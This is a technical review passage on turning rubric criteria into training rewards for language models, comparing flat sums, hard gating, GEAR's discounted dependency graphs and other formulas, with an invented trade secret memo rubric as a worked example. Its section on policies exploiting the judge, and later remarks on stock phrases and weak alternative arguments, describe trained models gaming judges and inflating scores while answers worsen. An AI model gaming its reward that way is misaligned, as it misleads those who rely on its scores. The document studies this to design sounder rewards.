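LEGIT depends on the court being right, or at least on its judgment being the answer a good response should match. To make this reasonable, Lee and colleagues excluded criminal cases, and civil cases that mentioned matters such as shares of negligence or compensation for suffering, because judges have discretion over the result. But a case can have a definite order and still depend on a question about which competent lawyers disagree, such as whether a rice cake caused a death or whether Harrow's precautions were reasonable.

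Suppose a court finds that Harrow's precautions were reasonable, that it had a trade secret, that Corbel misappropriated it and that the reverse engineering defence fails. One memo argues carefully that the unprotected meeting with a customer made the precautions inadequate, so Harrow has no secret and will lose. It also analyses the notebook and the laboratory story in the alternative and agrees with the court on both. A second memo discusses only the notebook and predicts that Harrow will win. With four issues below the root, the first memo scores 0 + 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and the second scores 5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 6.25, although most lawyers would prefer the first.

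German examination law forbids both of the errors in that result. Nagl explains that an examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons, although a weaker argument may still earn fewer points. An examiner also may not count an error again in later steps that are wrong only because of it. Nagl found no automatic grader that had been tested on either rule by October 2026. These rules protect candidates' rights, which a policy in training does not have. But a policy that loses points for every defensible disagreement with a court will learn to present contested questions as settled.

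Judgments also leave things out. Judges decide the points the parties raised and may stop once one point settles the case. A rubric drawn from the judgment therefore gives no credit to a response that finds a better argument. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with citations. At least 25 Supreme Court decisions in their data supported the same rule about cancelling a debtor's deals, but each judgment cited only one or two of them. Requiring the court's citation would have marked many correct answers wrong, so they left citations out of the score.

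Despite these limits, a judgment is a good guide to the issues a response should cover, since the parties had money at stake and lawyers to find those issues. It is less reliable for checking the response's conclusions. If a few lawyers find the opposite conclusion defensible, the rubric can treat the issue as a hard question in Gardner's sense and score only the reasons. Collections of judgments can help identify such questions, because courts have often decided similar facts both ways, as the examples on JusticeBot's website show.

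Follow-on errors are harder to score. Nagl proposes judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, which would restore the points o3 lost when it reasoned correctly from a wrong finding. That suits an exam, which tests skill. In training, it would also reward a memo that wrongly finds a trade secret and then calculates the damages consistently, so a rubric for client advice needs to limit that credit.

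## Training experiments that compare ways of adding up criteria

A training experiment can test how much credit a rubric should give for sound work built on an earlier mistake. None of the legal projects tested this, because none trained two policies on the same criteria with different formulas. The flat sum remains the usual choice, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the basic reward. Lv and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, changing only the formula and keeping the criteria, judge model and training procedure the same. Their own formula is GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards).

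### Discounting credit by doubt

GEAR is meant to prevent false credit, which is a reward or penalty for a criterion whose prerequisite or activation condition is absent. False credit can arise even if the judge model makes no mistakes, for example when it accurately scores a calculation of damages that nobody owes.

The method links each criterion (the child) to the criteria it depends on (its parents). Every link has a retention factor λ, the share of the child's credit that survives if the parent fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition. A program starts with the criteria that have no parents and works through the rest in order, calculating for each criterion i

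q_i = p_i × the product, over its parents j, of (q_j + (1 − q_j) λ_ji).

Here p_i is the judge's score and q_i is the adjusted score. The reward is the flat sum with q_i in place of p_i. If every λ is 1, the adjusted scores equal the judge's scores. If every λ is 0 and the judge's verdicts on parents are yes or no, the result is hard gating.

Suppose the judge model gives a memo 0.9 for its damages calculation, a criterion whose only parent is the liability analysis. The table shows the credit left for damages at two liability scores, with a hard gate that opens at 0.5.

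| Treatment of damages | Liability scored 0.3 | Liability scored 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weak prerequisite | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Activation condition | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Hard gating | 0 | 0.90 |

Soft discounting changes the credit gradually, whereas a hard gate moves it from nothing to everything on a small change in the judge's opinion.

Discounts also compound along a chain of prerequisites. The PLawBench answer about the divorced couple's lottery win earned 49 of 80 points, with half marks for facts, a quarter for statutes, 24 of 30 for reasoning and full marks for its conclusion. If facts and statutes are weak prerequisites for reasoning, the reasoning score of 0.8 is multiplied by 0.8 for facts and 0.7 for statutes, which gives 0.45. If reasoning is in turn a weak prerequisite for the conclusion, the conclusion's score falls from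 1 to 0.78, and the total drops to about 36.

In this example, the formula treats a half mark for facts as a 50 per cent chance that the facts are missing, when the answer may have given half of them. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scores need not be calibrated probabilities. Multiplying the scores also raises the conjunction problem, because the judge scored each child without assuming that its parents were met.

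### Drawing the graph

Before training, Lv and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, draw a graph of links between the rubric's criteria for each prompt. The model saw the prompt and the rubric but no answers, so the same graph applies to every answer to that prompt. It first gave each criterion a role: core requirement, helpful addition, penalty or condition of applicability. The roles limit the possible links. A core requirement can be a prerequisite for another core requirement, an addition or a penalty, while a condition of applicability can activate only additions and penalties. The model then labelled each possible link, and a program removed invalid links and broke any loops. On HealthBench, about half of the 21 possible links per rubric remained.

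Two people checked 180 of the surviving links. They accepted 91.7 per cent as real dependences, and 87.3 per cent of those had the right type, so about four in five of the checked links were both real and correctly typed. The audit covered only links that the model had drawn, and nobody measured how many it missed.

More seriously, a link can cancel a penalty that should apply. One example in the model's instructions links the criterion "Mentions the patient is pregnant" to a penalty for recommending a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy, and labels the link as activation. If the graph follows this example, a response that overlooks the pregnancy and recommends the medicine receives no penalty. The pregnancy is a fact in the prompt, but the parent criterion tests whether the response mentions it. Prerequisites can have a similar effect. If "identifies the relevant authorities" is a strong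 prerequisite for a 5-point penalty for inventing a case, a memo that fails to identify them loses only 1 point for the invention.

Activation links on positive criteria have a different weakness. If a memo can earn points for damages only when it finds Corbel liable, a memo that reasonably finds no secret on Harrow's original facts cannot earn the points available to a memo that finds one. GEAR would therefore still push the policy towards finding for Harrow.

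### What training produced

Lv and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three benchmarks: HealthBench, PLawBench's case analysis questions, and WritingBench, which covers long-form writing. Qwen3-8B scored the answers during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored the finished policies. Each figure in the table is the average of three runs.

| Policy and formula | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench | Average |
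|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, flat sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen, hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen, GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Llama, flat sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 66.6 |
| Llama, hard gating | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama, GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

Scores varied by less than one point between runs, so gains of five to eight points are unlikely to be due to chance in training. GEAR also added five to six points on average when Lv and colleagues used it in three existing training methods, including the explicit scoring of *Rubrics as Rewards*.

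When Lv and colleagues rescored the policies with HealthBench's official method, which is a flat sum, those trained with GEAR averaged 61.5 and those trained on the flat sum itself averaged 55.2. GEAR's advantage therefore does not depend on scoring the policies with its own formula.

One possible reason is that the graph filters out some of the judge's mistakes. If a judge model gives the liability analysis a low score but the damages a high one, the high score may well be wrong, and GEAR discounts it. If so, the benefit would shrink as judges improve. *RAR^2* (2026) handles such mistakes without a graph. It collects several verdicts from the judge on each criterion, estimates how reliable they are, and drops the unreliable criteria. This also beat strong baselines on three benchmarks, including HealthBench and PRBench. Comparing the two methods with the same judge would show how much of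 GEAR's gain comes from the dependences themselves.

Qwen gained 6.8 points on PLawBench and 6.2 on HealthBench, which is also slightly puzzling because PLawBench rubrics average only 1.94 links, against about 11 on HealthBench. For the 29 per cent of PLawBench graphs with no links, GEAR is identical to the flat sum. A link may matter more in a rubric with four criteria than in one with eleven. But the PLawBench test had only 50 questions, so its result is uncertain even though the training was repeated three times.

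Both policies date from 2024 and are small. In a single run with a 30-billion-parameter model, the flat sum scored 69.1, hard gating 66.7 and GEAR 75.8, so GEAR's advantage did not disappear at that size. The strongest current models are still far larger.

### Which part of the method helped

Several variants on HealthBench, all with the Qwen policy, help to separate the possible causes.

| Variant | Score | Change from flat sum |
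|---|---|---|
| Same number and types of links, placed at random | 55.8 | −0.9 |
| Real links, all with the same retention factor | 60.4 | +3.7 |
| Real links and types, hard gating | 54.6 | −2.1 |
| Real links and types, soft discounting (GEAR) | 62.9 | +6.2 |

The random graph is the most useful control. Discounting arbitrary criteria did not help, so the gain depends on which criteria the graph connects. The types of link added another 2.5 points.

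Lv and colleagues also tested stronger discounts by raising the retention factors to the fourth power, which lowers 0.6 to 0.13 and 0.2 to almost zero. The average across the three benchmarks fell from 72.6 to 68.0, still above the flat sum's 66.4 and hard gating's 64.0. Much of hard gating's poor performance therefore seems to come from turning the judge's doubt about a parent criterion into a yes or no.

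A rubric writer could also keep the flat sum and write the dependences into the criteria, for example by changing "calculates the damages" to "calculates the damages, having correctly found liability". Averaged over both policies, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR with the original wording reached 73.3. Rewriting alone therefore achieved more than half of GEAR's gain. That may be enough for a small project, though someone still has to identify the dependences.

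GEAR covers only part of what the legal formalisms can express. The omissions Lv and colleagues list include alternatives, compensation between criteria, and relations in which a further fact reverses a conclusion. In GEAR, a failed parent can only reduce a child's credit. If either of two findings would support a conclusion, GEAR discounts the conclusion when one is missing, even if the other is beyond doubt. Lv and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the best-supported parent, which would suit alternatives. That version scored 68.8, but it applied this rule to every criterion with several parents, including those that need them all.

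### A diagnostic that does not quite fit

Lv and colleagues also measured false credit directly. They calculated how much of a child's weight still reached the reward when the judge model scored the child at 0.5 or more and its parent below 0.5. They also measured how much credit survived when both scored at least 0.5, to check that a formula did not just suppress all credit. A second version of the test used 300 cases that people had labelled before seeing what each formula did.

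| Measure | Flat sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False credit, automatic cases | 0.092 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Deserved credit preserved, automatic cases | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| False credit, human-labelled cases | 0.082 | not reported | 0.010 |
| Deserved credit preserved, human-labelled cases | not reported | 0.23 | 0.65 |

GEAR removed 96.5 per cent of the false credit on the automatic cases, which is hard to reconcile with its retention factors. A child whose only parent fails completely keeps 60 per cent of its credit under a weak prerequisite and 20 per cent under a strong one. For only 3.5 per cent to remain overall, almost all the false credit would have to pass through activation links, unless many children had several failed parents at once. Lv and colleagues do not report how common each type of link is, but for two of the three benchmarks they instructed the model to use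 conditions of applicability rarely.

The figures for preserved credit are also odd. A hard gate should leave a child's credit untouched if its only parent passes, and 70 per cent of the criteria with parents have only one. The hard gate preserved just 0.19, which suggests that many parents were shut off by criteria further up, or that the gate was stricter than described. The human-labelled cases give a more believable figure for GEAR (0.65), but hard gating again preserved less than a quarter, so GEAR may have beaten a particularly poor hard gate.

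### When a harsh gate can work

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harsher gate and still reported gains. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about images. Each rubric divides its criteria into essential and additional ones. If an answer scores below 0.5 on one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, its reward is zero, however well it does on the additional criteria. Otherwise the reward is a weighted sum.

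Across three sets of training data, the policy trained with the gated rubric averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on fifteen benchmarks. The same policy trained only on whether its final answer was right averaged between 76.4 and 77.4, and the untrained model averaged 73.5. The gains over training on the final answer alone were between 0.8 and 1.7 points. Yu and colleagues did not test their rubric without the gate, so the extra criteria or the more careful checking may account for all of the improvement.

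Even so, there are good reasons why their gate might do less harm than the hard gating that Lv and colleagues tested:

- Their rubrics have about three criteria each, so there are fewer chances for a wrong verdict to shut the gate.
- Ordinary code checks about 60 per cent of the criteria. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or an option letter, and a program compares it with the correct value, which the language model never sees.
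- They trained the judge model for this work, and it reached 95 per cent accuracy on individual criteria. At that rate, three independent verdicts are all right 86 per cent of the time and eleven only 57 per cent.
- They kept only training questions on which at least one of the untrained model's eight answers failed an essential criterion, which removed questions the model already handled reliably.

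Whether an answer passes the gate also depends on the other answers in its group, because Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group before applying the gate. Suppose four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on an essential criterion, and the threshold is 0.5. Stretching raises the best score to 0.5, which counts as a partial success, so that answer can still earn a reward. The policy can then learn from a question that every answer got wrong. In a strong group, stretching can instead remove a reward. If the scores are 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the lowest becomes 0.5, and an answer that comes last in this way on two essential criteria gets nothing despite scoring 0.9 on both.

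Without such adjustments, a strict gate can stop learning. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared an all-or-nothing reward with other formulas. The table shows the results on 500 difficult HealthBench conversations, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.0 | 27.8 | 24.3 |
| All or nothing | 27.8 | 27.9 | 24.2 |
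| Flat sum | 29.6 | 29.9 | 25.4 |
| Equal weight for each category of criteria | 30.5 | 30.7 | 27.1 |
| POW3R | 32.7 | 31.5 | 28.1 |

The all-or-nothing reward had almost no effect. The untrained policies gave a perfect answer to fewer than 5 per cent of these test prompts. If the training prompts are similarly hard, all sixteen answers to most of them score zero, and the policy learns nothing from those prompts. A reward that requires every element, as the law does, therefore needs either easy criteria or partial credit for answers that meet only some of them.

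### Weights that follow the policy

POW3R, the last method in that table, changes the weights during training but not the relations between criteria. Tyagi and colleagues found that about half of all criteria were useless to an untrained policy at any given moment, because either all of its answers met them or none did. These criteria carried 45 to 51 per cent of the weight within their categories. Expert weights did not indicate which criteria they were.

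After each pass through the data, POW3R raises the weight of criteria on which the answers to a prompt differ and lowers the weight of those on which they agree. Each adjusted weight stays between 0.67 and 1.5 times the expert weight, and each category keeps its share of the total. On HealthBench, POW3R beat a flat sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points, and part of that gain came from balancing the categories. In a later comparison by other researchers, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a new method beat ordinary training by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, so POW3R beat ordinary training by about 0.9.

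POW3R and GEAR solve different problems and could work against each other. Suppose every answer to a prompt gets liability wrong, but some calculate damages neatly. POW3R would move weight from liability to damages because the answers differ only on damages, and this would increase the undeserved credit for damages. Applying GEAR's discounts first would shrink the differences in damages scores before POW3R measured them, but neither group tested the combination.

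Scoring criteria separately can also help, even when the checks stay the same. *Rubric as Reward*, a study of logic puzzles that is distinct from Gunjal and colleagues' similarly titled paper, trained a 3-billion-parameter model under five reward conditions. Programs can check three of the full rubric's five criteria: the answer, the format, and the validity of each step, which the theorem prover Z3 tests. The other two, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, need judgement. Rewarding the checkable criteria separately gave better accuracy than a single composite of the same checks. The accuracy with separate rewards, 51.8 per cent, was the highest of the five conditions and 6.6 points above the baseline, but that is only 11 more correct answers on 166 problems.

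The same study found that policies with nearly equal accuracy could differ greatly in the quality of their reasoning, and that training improved the checkable criteria but worsened the others. Similarly, in LEGIT the total rose while coverage, one of its parts, declined.

### Policies that exploit the judge

A better formula cannot protect a reward if the policy has learned to inflate the criterion scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this by giving a judge a known weakness, so that the reward rose by 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. They tried four features on each of two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the weakness in six of the eight cases.

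Training with the unaltered judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The policy found a feature sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers, so the most natural habits of good writing may be the easiest to abuse. Combining the criteria differently would not have helped, because the bonus applied to the total.

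Real judge models have weaknesses that nobody planted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared each judge's verdicts with those of three leading models from different companies. The three models unanimously rejected 39 per cent, weighted by importance, of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met early in training, and 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

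Both judges showed the same pattern of mistakes. The most common, at 32.9 per cent of 53,447 cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. This may explain why rewriting the criteria helped less than GEAR did. The criterion "Calculates the damages, having correctly found liability" has two parts, and a judge may mark it as met based on the calculation alone. Scoring liability and damages separately and combining the scores in code avoids that mistake.

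Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gating failed because gates discard deserved credit when a judge is unreliable. Another result complicates this explanation. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger relative of the training judge, on medical criteria, it wrongly marked criteria as met in 37.1 per cent of its verdicts and wrongly marked them as unmet in only 1 per cent. A judge like that would seldom close a gate by mistake. The smaller model may behave differently, particularly as Lv and colleagues used other instructions, so its error rates on parent criteria would be worth measuring before anyone rejects hard gating in general.

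Developers can watch for exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge, though a constant gap may only mean that one judge grades more generously.

Even an accurate judge can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three leading models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something,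 such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent depended on accuracy or on avoiding faults. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar incentive in mathematics, where a policy can raise its score by visibly checking and correcting itself without improving the answer.

A dependency graph cannot supply a missing criterion, and most of the evidence for GEAR is rubric scores, which would not reveal this kind of decline. Lv and colleagues also had people compare 250 pairs of answers without knowing which policy produced them. Excluding ties, people preferred GEAR's answer 72.9 per cent of the time. But they judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, and no medical or legal experts checked whether the answers were correct.

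## A trade secret rubric worked through

The differences between these formulas are easiest to see on a single rubric. The rubric below, for a memo on Harrow's dispute, is invented, and nobody has trained a policy on it. Because the original facts leave secrecy open, suppose the prompt adds three more: the customer signed a promise of confidentiality before seeing Harrow's formula, Corbel concedes that the formula was valuable, and Corbel's chemists analysed the tin only after Corbel's adhesive had gone on sale. On these facts, Harrow had a trade secret, Corbel misappropriated it, and Corbel is liable.

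| Criterion | Weight | Prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| A. Raises the question of whether Harrow kept the formula secret | 1 | None |
| B. Decides that question correctly | 2 | A |
| C. Raises the question of whether Corbel misappropriated the formula | 1 | None |
| D. Decides that question correctly | 2 | C |
| E. Reaches the right conclusion on liability | 4 | B and D |

Every link is a strong prerequisite, so under soft discounting a criterion keeps 0.2 of its credit (the value Lv and colleagues use) when a prerequisite fails completely. The hard gate gives a criterion no credit if the judge model scores any of its prerequisites below 0.5.

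### Two memos under three formulas

The first memo analyses the notebook correctly and concludes that Corbel is liable, but it never mentions secrecy. The flat sum gives it (1 + 2 + 4) / 10 = 0.70. Hard gating removes the 4 points for the conclusion, because the memo didn't establish whether there was a secret, and leaves 0.30. Soft discounting keeps a fifth of those 4 points, for a score of (1 + 2 + 0.8) / 10 = 0.38.

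The second memo is complete and correct, but the judge model's assessment of the memo's treatment of secrecy is uncertain, and B gets only 0.4. The flat sum loses 1.2 points and comes to 0.88. Hard gating also removes the conclusion's 4 points, which leaves 0.48. Under soft discounting the conclusion keeps 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 of its credit, or 2.08 points, and the total is about 0.69.

A third memo is useful for comparison. It raises secrecy, wrongly decides that Harrow had no secret, and concludes that Corbel is not liable.

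| Memo | Flat sum | Hard gating | Soft discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses secrecy, guesses the outcome | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Complete, but B scored at 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gets secrecy wrong, and so the outcome too | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

### What the policy learns from each

Suppose the policy decides secrecy correctly with probability p when it raises the issue, and its conclusion follows from that decision. It then scores 1 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, an average of 0.4 + 0.6p under every formula. If it skips secrecy and declares Corbel liable, it scores 0.70 under the flat sum, so a policy that gets secrecy right less than half the time scores higher by leaving it out. Under hard gating and soft discounting, skipping secrecy scores lower than getting it wrong, so raising it is always better. The flat sum's incentive to skip issues may partly explain why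 coverage fell in LEGIT.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar effect on a larger scale after training Qwen3-4B on a flat sum of medical criteria. The model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria test, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The proposed explanation is that each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward however hard it is to meet, so easy advice can make up for a missed decision.

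The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and credits a group only if every criterion in it is met. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, and grouping the original criteria without rewording them reached 34.9. Both scores are well above the flat sum's but still far below the untrained model's. If p_j is the chance that the policy meets criterion j, and the chances are independent, improving on one criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to the product of p_j over the other criteria in its group. A policy whose memos raise secrecy but rarely decide it correctly would therefore get almost no reward for raising it.

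But grouping would not fix the rubric for Harrow. The obvious groups are secrecy (A and B), misappropriation (C and D) and the conclusion (E). The memo that misses secrecy would lose only the first group's reward and still score 0.70, because rewards are added across groups and E's prerequisites are in other groups. Putting all five criteria in one group would reduce the score to 0. But when the medical experiment used a single group, all the answers to a prompt received the same reward in about two thirds of cases, which left nothing to learn from them.

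Hard gating stops the policy from gaining reward by guessing, but it makes the reward jump at the threshold. If the score for B on an otherwise perfect memo moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the gated reward rises from 0.50 to 0.90, whereas the discounted reward moves by 0.01. Training then strongly favors whatever phrasing gets B past the threshold. Under the gate that Yu and colleagues used, with B, D and E as the essential criteria and no stretching of scores, the complete memo would receive 0.92 with B at 0.6 but 0 with B at 0.4.

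Softening a gate can also go too far. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit presentations, found that a rule like Mind2Web 2's often failed to reward partial progress. *PPT-Eval* instead averages the critical criteria and subtracts up to 0.3 for faults in the others. With B, D and E critical, the complete memo would score 0.80 and the memo that misses secrecy would score 0.52, because averaging again lets a correct conclusion make up for missing secrecy.

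Soft discounting separates the first two memos by 0.31, compared with 0.18 for each of the other two formulas. It still rewards some guesses. A memo that finds no secret but declares Corbel liable scores 0.48, more than the 0.40 for a consistent memo with the same mistake. The method also needs a judge whose scores reflect its uncertainty. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that judges' probabilities tend to bunch near 0 and 1, so using them is close to using yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge scores B at 0.02 instead of 0.4, the complete memo falls from 0.69 to 0.49.

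### Two routes to misappropriation

The graph so far omits Harrow's two arguments for misappropriation, breach of confidence and improper means. Suppose the rubric's author adds a criterion for each argument, worth no points, and makes both criteria prerequisites of D.

A memo that proves improper means and doesn't discuss breach of confidence now keeps only 0.2 of its credit for D. The loss carries over to the conclusion, which keeps 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. An otherwise perfect memo scores (1 + 2 + 1 + 0.4 + 1.44) / 10 = 0.58, although the law requires only one of the two arguments. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that the court in *K & G* did not need to decide on breach of confidence, because improper means were enough. The policy would learn to argue both routes at length in every memo, even when one is hopeless.

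An automatic rubric writer could easily make this mistake. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) instructs a language model to split a criterion into parts joined by "and", each a necessary aspect of the original. A model that applied these instructions to "establishes misappropriation" might well list both arguments as necessary.

The legal formalisms express the relation as two rules with the same conclusion, or as an acceptance condition with an "or". Researchers who turn logical specifications into rewards have a standard translation, which *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) sets out: "and" becomes the lowest score and "or" the highest. If u is the score for showing that Corbel used the formula, c the score for showing a confidential relationship, and h the score for showing improper means, the support for misappropriation is

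m = max(h, min(u, c)).

The credit for D, after the discount for C, is multiplied by 0.2 + 0.8m. The memo that proves only improper means has m = 1 and scores 1.00. Taking the maximum is correct only where the law has an "or". If the author also used a maximum to combine the two prerequisites of the conclusion, the memo that misses secrecy would get back its full 4 points and score 0.70.

This rule requires three more verdicts from the judge model for every memo, and a lawyer has to mark which arguments are alternatives. It also gives the policy no reward for improving the weaker argument. A rubric author who wants both arguments in the memo, perhaps because the client is preparing for trial, needs to add a separate criterion.

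A policy could exploit the maximum by offering many weak arguments and relying on the judge to accept one. If a judge accepts a bad argument one time in ten, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of two bad arguments 19 per cent of the time and one or more of five 41 per cent of the time. The rubric's author can limit this by listing the permitted alternatives. Replacing the maximum with 1 − (1 − h)(1 − g), where g is the score for breach of confidence, would make the problem worse, because two arguments that each score 0.5 would together score 0.75 instead of 0.5.

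### A defence that the facts may not raise

The rubric should also cover Corbel's laboratory story, since a memo that ignores it hasn't justified the conclusion. The author might add the criterion "explains why the laboratory work does not defeat the claim" and make it a prerequisite of E. A memo that ignores the story would then score 0.68, which seems about right.

Suppose the author reuses the rubric for a prompt in which Corbel says nothing about a laboratory. A perfect memo doesn't mention one either, so the judge scores the new criterion at 0 and the memo also gets 0.68. To earn the rest, the policy would have to invent a defence and refute it.

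Logic programs and Carneades both treat a defence as an exception, which has no effect until someone supports it. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues write the top of their graph in this way: the plaintiff wins if there was a trade secret and a misappropriation, and not if the defendant has ownership rights in the information. For the rubric, let r be 1 if the prompt raises the defence and 0 if it doesn't, and let f be the score for answering it. The credit for the conclusion is multiplied by

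1 − 0.8r(1 − f).

If there is no laboratory story, r is 0 and the factor is 1. The factor falls to 0.2 if there is a story and the memo gives no answer.

The author has to set r for each defence and each prompt, which takes little work for one laboratory story but more for a prompt with ten pages of facts. The value of r has to come from the prompt. If the judge model set it by checking whether the memo discusses the defence, the policy could avoid the whole test by never mentioning a laboratory.

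Even with r fixed, a policy can learn a stock reply. If the defence fails in nearly every training prompt, one dismissive sentence about dates will usually earn f. The training set therefore needs some prompts in which Corbel finished its laboratory work before the launch and the defence succeeds. A discount can't turn "liable" into "not liable", so for those prompts the author has to change the correct answers to D and E and reword the criterion about the defence.

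ProRubric has a related device that cancels credit rather than a claim. Each group of criteria ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. The policy cannot offset the fault with extra points, as it could with a negative weight. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, removing these clauses lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 36.8 to 34.5, a drop no larger than the variation between training runs. Because one mistaken verdict by the judge can void a whole group, failure clauses suit faults that a program can check. In a legal rubric, "relies on a case that does not exist" would be a natural one, since a program can check whether a citation exists.

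### Factors that outweigh one another

The remaining gap is inside criterion B. The employees' promises, the small number of people with access, the meeting with the customer, and the promise the customer signed all bear on secrecy. If the rubric's author makes each a prerequisite of B, a memo that leaves out the number of people with access scores 0.58. A memo that overlooks the customer's promise gets the same score, although that promise is the only answer to the most damaging fact in the file.

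An abstract dialectical framework can express this relation with an ordered list of tests. Bench-Capon's *Explaining Legal Decisions Using IRAC* gives the list for secrecy towards outsiders. The claim that the plaintiff kept the secret is accepted if the plaintiff restricted the disclosures. Otherwise, it is rejected if the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders. If neither test applies, the claim is accepted, which puts the burden on the defendant. In *Boeing*, the claim was accepted under the first test because the company that received the drawings had promised to keep them confidential.

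On the illustration's facts, the first test is again decisive. The rubric can then use a single supporting criterion, "explains that the customer's promise protected the formula at the meeting", with score k, and multiply the credit for B by 0.2 + 0.8k. The score for the memo that omits the number of people with access returns to 1.00, and the memo that overlooks the customer's promise still scores 0.58.

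On the original facts, the customer had signed nothing and lawyers could disagree, so no single test should decide the credit for B. To reward weighing both sides, the credit becomes min(x, y), where x is the score for the strongest reason on the memo's own side and y is the score for answering the strongest reason against it, whichever side the memo takes. Suppose one memo explains the employees' promises well (0.9) but barely addresses the meeting (0.3), while another argues that the meeting destroyed secrecy (0.8) and explains why the employees' promises don't repair the damage (0.7). The minimum gives 0.3 and 0.7, whereas an average would give 0.60 and 0.75. Because the rubric has no single right answer, the conclusion should earn its points for following from the memo's own findings.

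A memo on Harrow's side can answer the meeting by arguing either that Harrow's other precautions outweigh the disclosure or that the disclosure was too limited to count, and y should take the higher of the two arguments' scores. Bench-Capon illustrates the second argument with *Trandes*, in which the plaintiff had offered a demonstration disk of its software for $100. The disk ran only in demonstration mode, few people enquired, and the court held that such limited disclosure did not destroy secrecy.

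Ordered tests have two drawbacks. A lawyer has to defend the order, and one faulty test can make many results wrong, as the test for reverse engineering did in the first graph by Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues.

The policy can also learn from ordered tests which sentence is worth most. It could then write "the disclosure was restricted" in every memo, including those where nobody had signed anything. Judges are prone to accept such claims. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted cases of wrongly given credit, 21.1 per cent were answers that matched the topic of a criterion but not its precise claim, and in 17.9 per cent the judge had inferred a claim that the answer never made. Under the min(x, y) rule, the policy can always argue for whichever side has the easier stock arguments, or present a weak objection as the strongest one and refute that. Naming the strongest reason on each side in the rubric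 prevents the second trick. Developers can check for the first by tracking how often the policy finds for each side on prompts that experts consider open.

### Memos that fail on one criterion

A sound memo and copies of it with one change each can be used to test this rubric before training. The sound memo argues both routes to misappropriation, mentions every factor and answers the laboratory story. The table gives the score that each formula should produce if the judge model makes no mistakes and accepts a correct decision however the memo reached it. The "all prerequisites" formula uses the graph with every added criterion treated as a prerequisite, and the "revised" formula uses the rules for alternatives, defences and decisive factors.

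| Memo | Flat sum of A to E | All prerequisites | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound memo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Never raises secrecy | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Decides secrecy wrongly | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Decides misappropriation wrongly | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Reaches the wrong conclusion | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overlooks the customer's promise | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Asserts misappropriation without showing either route | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
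| Ignores the laboratory story | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
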